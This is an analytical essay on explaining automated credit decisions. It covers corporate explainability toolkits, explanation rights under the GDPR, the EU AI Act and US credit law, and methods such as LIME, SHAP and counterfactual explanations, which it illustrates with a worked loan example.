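Microsoft's InterpretML also includes a model that people can read directly and methods for explaining opaque ones. Several of these methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Another trains a simple model to imitate the opaque one. In the loan example, the simple model could be a new points card, but a card that only adds and subtracts points cannot reproduce all four of the network's scores.

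Most of these tools suit a model that takes a fixed list of facts and returns a score or a category, as the lender's network does. De Laat says the What-If Tool works on models that classify cases or predict a number, and its illustration uses census data to predict income. Facebook's Captum, built for deep neural networks, comes closer to current systems. But a large language model takes text of any length and writes text in reply, so an engineer has no short list of facts to change one at a time, and two paragraphs of output are harder to compare than scores of 20 and 60. The companies developed these tools before chatbots became common, so having them is weak evidence that a company can explain a chatbot's conclusions.

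Even for simpler models, explanations seldom reached the people affected. De Laat cites research by Bhatt and colleagues (2020), who found that companies using explanation tools mostly gave them to their own engineers to check models for obvious faults, and that end users were not yet receiving explanations. Kaur and colleagues introduced data scientists to two explanation tools and found that most did not properly understand them. Some trusted the output too readily, apparently because the tools were public and looked transparent, while others became suspicious and were reluctant to use them.

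Companies outside this group had made less progress. In a 2019 McKinsey survey that de Laat cites, only 19% of firms using AI recognised explainability as a risk and were working to reduce that risk. Among the firms McKinsey considered most successful with AI, the figure was 42%.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", which means trying to look ethical out of self-interest, often in the hope of avoiding regulation. De Laat concludes that Google, Microsoft and IBM were not *merely* ethics washing, because they produced things of real value. He considers the effect on regulation, the constraints inside companies, and the complaint that software is the wrong kind of answer.

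He argues that the companies' principles did not delay regulation, because public pressure soon led the companies to call for laws. In January 2018, Microsoft was asking for more time to agree on basic principles before governments made new rules. Six months later, it wanted legislation on facial recognition. In January 2020, Google's chief executive accepted the need for regulation.

This shows that the companies changed their position, but it doesn't show that their earlier promises had no effect, because nobody knows how quickly governments would have acted without them. De Laat also reports that SAP presented a voluntary code of conduct as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation", which is close to what the critics suspected. A company may also sincerely support regulation and still try to soften it, as IBM may have done when it wanted governments to treat certification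 under agreed standards as evidence of compliance with the law.

De Laat admits that he cannot say much about what happens inside companies, because he could see the committees and procedures they announced but not whether these had changed or stopped any product. The incidents that became public were not encouraging. He reports that Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and two months later fired a colleague who had supported her. Google has since reported carrying out more than 500 reviews under its principles in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. The count is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many products changed as a result.

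The objection to technical fixes is the most relevant to explainability. Powles and Nissenbaum argue that people working on such fixes always aim to repair an AI system, never to use a different system or none at all. By their argument, a toolkit helps the lender in the loan example describe its neural network when the lender could have kept the points card. IBM's old rule allowed for rejecting a system, since it would have kept an unexplainable one off the market.

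De Laat replies that tools can help advance an ethical debate. Researchers in universities and companies had already recognised that a judge, a patient and an engineer need different explanations, and software let them try some out. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies achieved nothing. IBM's toolkit also includes models that people can read directly, so a lender could use one of them instead of a neural network.

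But de Laat's standard is low, because a single useful program is enough to clear a company of *mere* ethics washing. A company can publish excellent software and still fail to keep its promise to the people affected. On his own evidence, this was usually the case in 2021, when engineers had the tools but end users were not getting explanations. He leaves open whether companies that had published principles and apparently done nothing else were ethics washing.

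### How many companies publish and apply AI policies

More recent figures cover many more companies, but in less detail. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read each company's public documents and answered each question in a questionnaire where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

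| What companies report publicly | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Following a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

None of these figures measures how many companies explain individual conclusions, but some cover things a company would need to do so. A lender without a register of its models might struggle to establish which version it used to refuse an application, and a lender that cannot trace who is responsible cannot refer the applicant to that person.

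The low figures probably understate what companies do, because the researchers counted only what they could find in public documents or what companies told them. A firm with a strict but undisclosed policy on human oversight would look the same as a firm with none. In its own summary, Thomson Reuters states that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, but the researchers found only that 72% do not report conducting any.

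The report also contradicts itself on how many companies follow at least one framework. One page gives 28.7%, but according to the text beside it, nearly nine in ten companies cite none. The text fits the 13% given elsewhere, so 28.7% is probably a misprint.

The sample leans towards large companies, which publish more. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. The share for all companies is therefore likely to be lower than 43.7%. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 1,000 companies from the same project, which found a slightly higher share of 48%. The two samples differ, so this is not evidence of a decline. In the smaller sample, only 38% of US companies had published AI policies, even though most of the best-known AI developers are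 American.

Among the companies that cite a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, while only 12% cite NIST's voluntary framework and 10% cite the international technical standards. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as a sign that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. That is plausible, but a company that says it will obey a law is promising only what it already has to do.

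## What the law accepts as an explanation

A company can decide what counts as an explanation in its own policy, but the law sometimes overrides that decision. If the imaginary lender refuses an applicant in the European Union or the United States, she may be legally entitled to an explanation, whatever the lender has promised. A court or regulator can then rule that the explanation she received was inadequate.

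### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

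There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and expected consequences. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating rights themselves, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

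### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian federal court found this insufficient in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to enforce it because it thought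 the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new.

CK took the city to court in Vienna, where the judges saw clear signs that the information was also wrong. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company had apparently not explained the calculation that led to her being refused the contract.

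An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

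The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it.

A bare formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore can't meet the requirement by giving the loan applicant a printout of the network's parameters. The Court added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

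The judgment is less definite about what explanation would be enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court said that for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

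The lender in the loan example could give such an explanation, without knowing what any parameter does, by telling the applicant that she would have scored 60 without the debt and 30 with an older job. But since the Court left the assessment to national judges, the lender cannot be certain that these scores would always be enough.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the lender scored her with the network but explained the refusal with the old points card, it would describe a procedure it had not applied, even though both methods give the same result. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the real profile and the result it had communicated to CK.

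However, CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. She has a separate right to see her personal data and make sure it is correct, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give her a general right to the formula or to other customers' scores. She could therefore accept a false explanation that sounded reasonable, and it might take a regulator or a court to discover that it was false.

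### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if it would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. Trade secrets and other people's personal data deserve protection, but they do not justify refusing someone all information. A company that wants to withhold information on these grounds must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

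The lender may therefore be able to withhold its parameters from the applicant, but not from a judge. The explanation the applicant is entitled to may reveal little about the network anyway. When the network uses only two facts, the scores of 20, 30 and 60 reveal three of its four possible results, but with thirty facts a few such scores would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the model.

### Two duties under the EU AI Act

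The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, creditworthiness assessment.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and any technical features that provide information to explain its output. A provider that knew its network was unreliable for applicants with both a new job and high debt would have to tell the lender, but Article 13 does not entitle the applicant to anything.

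Article 86 does. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online guide to the Act, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on several conditions:

- The deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
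- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose the lender's employee sees the score of 20, reads the file and refuses the loan himself. The lender would have to explain that the network supplied a score, that applicants normally need 45, that the employee could overrule the score, and that he refused mainly because of the debt.

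It is unclear whether the lender would also have to explain why the network gave her 20. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information people receive must enable them to challenge AI decisions effectively. Someone who knew only that a network had been involved could hardly do that, so BEUC's reading would require more than a description of the procedure.

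Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that the article matters only when the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation. On that view, the applicant would rely on the GDPR if the software refused her automatically, and on Article 86 if an employee made the decision himself using the score.

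### When the AI Act's duties apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

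Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended provision on dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, applies the Act generally from that date, with listed exceptions. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions.

The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. An applicant could still argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the postponement does not cover the annex itself.

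But another amended provision, Article 111, makes that argument difficult. If a system is already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. This covers every credit-scoring system in use today. Neither provision mentions Article 86 by name, but the natural reading is that an applicant refused credit in October 2026 cannot yet rely on it.

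Under Article 111, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model after the deadline without the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier that sold its network to one lender in November 2027 could therefore sell it to another in 2029 without the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. None of this affects the GDPR, which for now is the more useful law for a European applicant.

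### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, refuse a higher credit limit or make an account's terms worse. They must either send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty is the same whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

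The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains how creditors must give reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor that denies an application must state the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as in "You scored 20 and needed 45." The reasons must be factors the creditor actually scored, and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. If the real reason is missing from a standard form, the creditor cannot tick the closest alternative.

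These rules also require faithfulness, but much less detail than the Court of Justice did. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If "age of automobile" was a reason for the refusal, for example, the creditor must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The imaginary applicant's high debt is clearly a principal reason for her refusal. It is less clear whether her new job is one too, because it counted against her only in combination with the debt. If the lender listed both facts without explaining this, she might wait until her job was no longer new, apply again, and be refused again with a score of 30.

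The circular applied the duty to opaque models. Creditors could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own methods was no defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors had to be able to validate the approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This position is close to IBM's old rule that unexplainable systems should stay off the market, but it is based on a statute.

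The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, although a copy on its website in July 2026 carried no notice of this. The circular was one of 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew, without disputing their content, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau might reinstate some of them after a review. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office that represents small businesses, also describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

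The withdrawal did not change the underlying duty, because the Act and Regulation B still carry the weight of law. As the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025), the withdrawn documents were not regulations and did not have that legal force. Applicants can no longer cite the circular as the bureau's current position, but they can still argue that a lender must give accurate reasons however complicated its model is. That argument looks strong because the duty does not depend on the technology a creditor uses.

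### The three standards compared

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions, by any method |
| What the person can obtain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
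| A likely answer to the applicant | "Without the debt you would have scored 60. With an older job you would have scored 30." | "The network gave you a low score, and our employee refused you mainly because of your debt." | "Your debt was too high." |
| Position in October 2026 | Applies | Formally applies, but probably not to existing systems | Applies, without the guidance on complex models |

Of the three laws, only US law requires nothing beyond the main reasons for a particular decision. Article 86 alone expressly requires an explanation of the system's role, and the "main elements" it also requires may turn out to be much the same as the American reasons. The GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, requires the fullest explanation of how the result was reached, and is the most likely to help the applicant predict how a change in her circumstances would affect it.

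None of the three gives her a general right to the model's internal workings. A data protection authority, however, can require all the information it needs for its tasks. The European Union's amending law also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems, order operators to give it access to their systems and explain them.

A lender can therefore satisfy these laws without knowing what happens inside its network, provided that what it tells the applicant is accurate.

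### When the supplier holds the evidence

To give an accurate account, the lender must be able to find out what happened. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. An AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software, business rules and people, and different companies may control different parts of it. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings, the thresholds or later processing.

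Suppose the lender rents its network from a supplier and refuses the applicant in May. The supplier updates the network in June, and she asks for an explanation in July. The lender's log contains her details and her score of 20. To find out what she would have scored without the debt, the lender must run the altered application through the May version. If that version is gone, the lender can only test the new one, and the results would describe a procedure it did not use on her application.

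The same problem could arise with a points card if the supplier changed the points and kept no copy, so it does not depend on the opacity of neural networks. It should be easier to solve than opacity, but very few firms report keeping even a formal register of their models, as the figures on company practice showed.

When a company buys a credit score from an agency, EU law partly places the duty to explain the score on the agency, which holds the evidence. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This helps explain why CK could seek an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had scored her, even though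 it was the phone operator that had refused her.

That reasoning may not apply to a supplier that only hosts a model for the lender to run on its own applicants. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, and US law places it on the creditor. An American lender that relies on an outside credit score must usually disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it. The CFPB noted that listing those factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

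Article 13 of the AI Act should help deployers once it applies, but the general instructions it requires will not let the lender reconstruct one refusal in May. The Act's requirements for automatic logs are closer to what the lender needs, but they have been postponed too. Article 25 also requires many companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and technical access. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaches of this duty, but the duty benefits the provider that builds the system, not a lender that buys the finished product.

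Until then, the lender depends largely on its contract with the supplier. The contract could require the supplier to record which version produced each score, keep old versions, and answer questions about them for as long as an applicant might complain. A large bank may be able to negotiate this, but a small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms and still owe the applicant an explanation.

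## Explanations from inputs and outputs

A lender can learn a good deal about a refusal by changing the application, running its network again and comparing the scores. Many of the tools in the company toolkits do some version of this. They don't require access to the inside of the network, so they also suit a lender that rents its network, as long as the supplier allows enough queries.

The methods differ in which input changes they test and how they summarise the results. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, SHAP divides one score among the inputs that produced it, and a counterfactual method searches for the smallest input change that would reverse the decision.

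### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image, whatever form the model itself uses.
2. Make many variants of the input by leaving out parts at random.
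3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely the variant resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum with a limited number of terms, so that errors on the closest variants count most.

The terms of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

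L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the closeness weight, L adds up the weighted squared differences between f and g, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated.

The loan example has only four possible applications, so the lender can try them all. The simple model is a points card that imitates the network near the refused applicant. The card depends on the weights, which the engineer chooses.

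| Weight on her own application, on those that differ in one fact, and on the one that differs in both | Card starts at | New job | High debt | Card's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 55 | 0 | −30 | 25 |
| 1, ½, ⅕ | 60 | −4 | −34 | 22 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 70 | −10 | −40 | 20 |

All three cards show that the debt mattered most, but they differ on whether the new job mattered at all. No points card can show that a new job helps people without debt and hurts people with it. The third card matches the network exactly on three applications but gives 70 to someone with neither debt nor a new job, whose real score is 50.

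Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing the result to the user, which seems a sensible minimum for anyone who relies on LIME.

With thirty facts, the lender could not try every combination. LIME would work from a random sample, so a second run could produce a different card. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warned users not to overlook them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tried LIME and SHAP in a fairness audit on synthetic data and found SHAP more stable.

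LIME can still be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of new posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Approximate weights are enough to see that such a classifier would fail on posts from anywhere else.

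### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the facts about the applicant and the winnings are the score.

What a fact adds can depend on which other facts are already in place. The Shapley value therefore averages over every order in which the facts could arrive. For fact i out of n facts, it is

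φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from a reference applicant. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before fact i.

The reference is a person with neither a new job nor high debt, who scores 50. The two factors can be added in either order, and each order gets half the weight.

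| Order | New job adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| New job first, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Debt first, then new job | 20 − 30 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Average | 0 | −30 |

SHAP therefore gives the debt −30 and the new job 0. These add up to the gap between 50 and her score of 20.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of assigning points that has three properties. The points must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent fact must get no points (missingness). If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its points must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, which is why the second card above gave the applicant 22 instead of 20. With a particular choice of weights, LIME's fitting step yields the Shapley values exactly.

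These guarantees did not prevent a misleading result. The new job receives 0 because it raises the score by 10 points in one order and lowers it by 10 in the other. The lender would be wrong to tell the applicant that her new job had made no difference, since she would have scored 30 with an older job. The problem does not arise with the points card, where a new job adds 10 points in both orders.

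### The choice of reference

The result also changes with the reference applicant. If that applicant already has high debt and scores 30, the refused applicant differs only in her job, so the new job receives −10 and the debt receives 0.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | New job | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| High debt only | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| New job only | 60 | 0 | −40 |
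| Average of all four, if equally common | 40 | −2.5 | −17.5 |

Every row adds up to 20 and is calculated correctly. The number for the new job has no meaning until the lender says who the applicant is compared with. An indebted applicant who wonders whether she should have stayed in her old job needs the second row. An auditor who asks why this applicant did worse than a typical one needs something like the fourth row. SHAP normally starts from an average of this kind.

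This choice could have legal consequences. American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the new job would appear to be a principal reason in the second row but not in the first or third. A lender could therefore leave a reason out of its letter by changing the reference, without altering the network or miscalculating.

Engineers must also choose how to fill in the facts they leave out. One version of SHAP draws them from everyone in the data, and another draws them only from people who share the facts already in place. The second version can give points to a fact the model never uses. For example, if indebted people tended to live in one district, it could attribute part of the debt's effect on the model's output to the district.

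An explanation may also depend on how a fact is represented in the model's input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on numbers entered as exact figures or grouped into bands, and cites a 2025 conference paper that found SHAP sensitive to such choices. The lender might get a different explanation for the same person if it recorded a debt as "high" instead of as an amount.

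### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, without dividing up the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

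They turned the search for such a statement into a minimisation. Let x be the applicant's facts, f the model and y′ the desired output. The method looks for the altered facts x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the altered application's output is far from the desired output, y′. The second part, d, measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The computer raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to y′. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the network's parameters instead of the facts.

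The lender accepts any score of 45 or more, so in its case only a shortfall should count as a miss.

| Altered application | Facts changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new job | 1 | 30 | Refused |
| Without the high debt | 1 | 60 | Granted |
| Without either | 2 | 50 | Granted |

The smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan is removing her debt. The explanation "Without the high debt you would have scored 60 and received the loan" is true of the network, and she can use it. But it leaves out her new job, because changing only the job would not have got her the loan.

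Removing both facts would also have worked, so there are two valid counterfactuals, one of them larger than necessary. Real models usually have more. A network that also used income might approve her with her current debt if she earned more, and whether that is a smaller change than paying off the debt depends on how the lender compares the two. The search can also reach different counterfactuals from different starting points. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

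In their own experiment, the explanations depended heavily on how they measured distance. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the answer under one measure was a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same exam score. After they adjusted for how widely each number varies, the answer was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. The first measure also produced an impossible grade average of −1.6 for another student.

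As a better default, they divided each change by the typical spread of that fact in the data and added up the results. This tends to produce answers that alter only a few facts, which makes them easier to understand. The lender would still have to rule out impossible answers, and ideally useless ones such as "if you were ten years younger".

Counterfactuals can expose discrimination in a single case. When Wachter and colleagues allowed only the two recorded values for race, the counterfactuals for Black students always included changing their race to white, so the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant. The one above, for example, omits the applicant's job, even though it lowered the score by 10 points. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommended statistics on large numbers of decisions.

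Counterfactual explanations work less well on images. The smallest change that makes a network label a photograph differently is often many tiny pixel adjustments that people can barely see. Describing those adjustments is accurate, but it doesn't help people understand why the network chose the original label.

### Explanations that hardly depended on the model

By 2018 researchers had many attribution methods for images but little idea which of them worked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. Most of these methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Calculating gradients normally requires access to the network's internals, so these are not strictly closed-box methods, but the idea behind the test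 applies to any explanation.

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful explanation should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new images, so a faithful explanation of its outputs should look different from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

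Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their pictures stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and doesn't depend on the network or its training.

The results were less clear for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, the signs of its values no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation. Someone checking by eye might therefore have accepted the explanation even though the randomised network had learned nothing.

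This was strong evidence against judging explanations by appearance, but weaker evidence against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the check on these tasks. The paper concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it badly.

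Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier with built-in explanations and found that the explanations changed substantially when the classifier's parameters were randomized.

### Methods that disagree

A lender that applies several explanation methods to the same loan refusal may get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same output. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

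The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. They used data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs, and checked whether the methods chose the same important features, in the same order and with the same sign.

The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. Disagreement was severe for text. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in news items in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of an image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which ranked patches, had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), while two gradient methods that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

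The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas SHAP compares the case with a reference that may be very different. In the loan example, four rows of correct arithmetic gave the new job three different values. But an applicant who receives only one of these answers cannot know that another method would have produced a different one. Most of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues surveyed also had no principled way to choose between methods.

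*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses disagreement between explanation methods by adding their agreement to the goals of training, so that an engineer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may produce a model that is easier to explain, but agreement does not prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can share the same fault.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

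An applicant might use an attribution to find out whether raising her income would raise or lower her score, and an engineer might use one to check whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, an answer based only on the attribution may be no better than a random guess.

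The theorem has conditions:

- The attribution method must be complete, meaning that its points add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the points it would get on its own.
- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range in question.
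- The possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the person with simple behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user must know nothing else that narrows down the possible models, such as a special structure in the data.

Suppose a network scores people only on the size of their debt. The applicant scores 20 and the average score is 50, so completeness requires the debt's attribution to be −30. One such network might raise her score as soon as she repaid €100, while another might lower it at first and raise it only after she had repaid much more. Her debt's attribution is −30 in both networks, so she cannot tell from the attribution what a small repayment would do.

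The proof shows that for any behaviour near a person and any attribution, some model has both. A reliable test has to give the right answer whichever of these models the lender has. A user who randomly predicts "the score will rise" 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the cases where it rises and 30% of the cases where it falls, and these two rates add up to 100%. By the theorem, no rule based on such attributions can guarantee a total above 100%.

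SHAP still recovers the effects exactly when a model only adds up its features, as the points card does. The theorem does not directly cover the loan network, whose two facts are either true or false, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few possible values. But the 0 for the new job illustrates the same false inference on a smaller scale.

Because a guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold in practice, the researchers tested the methods on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, and checked the attributions against how the networks behaved when the features changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method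 was close to random guessing on images.

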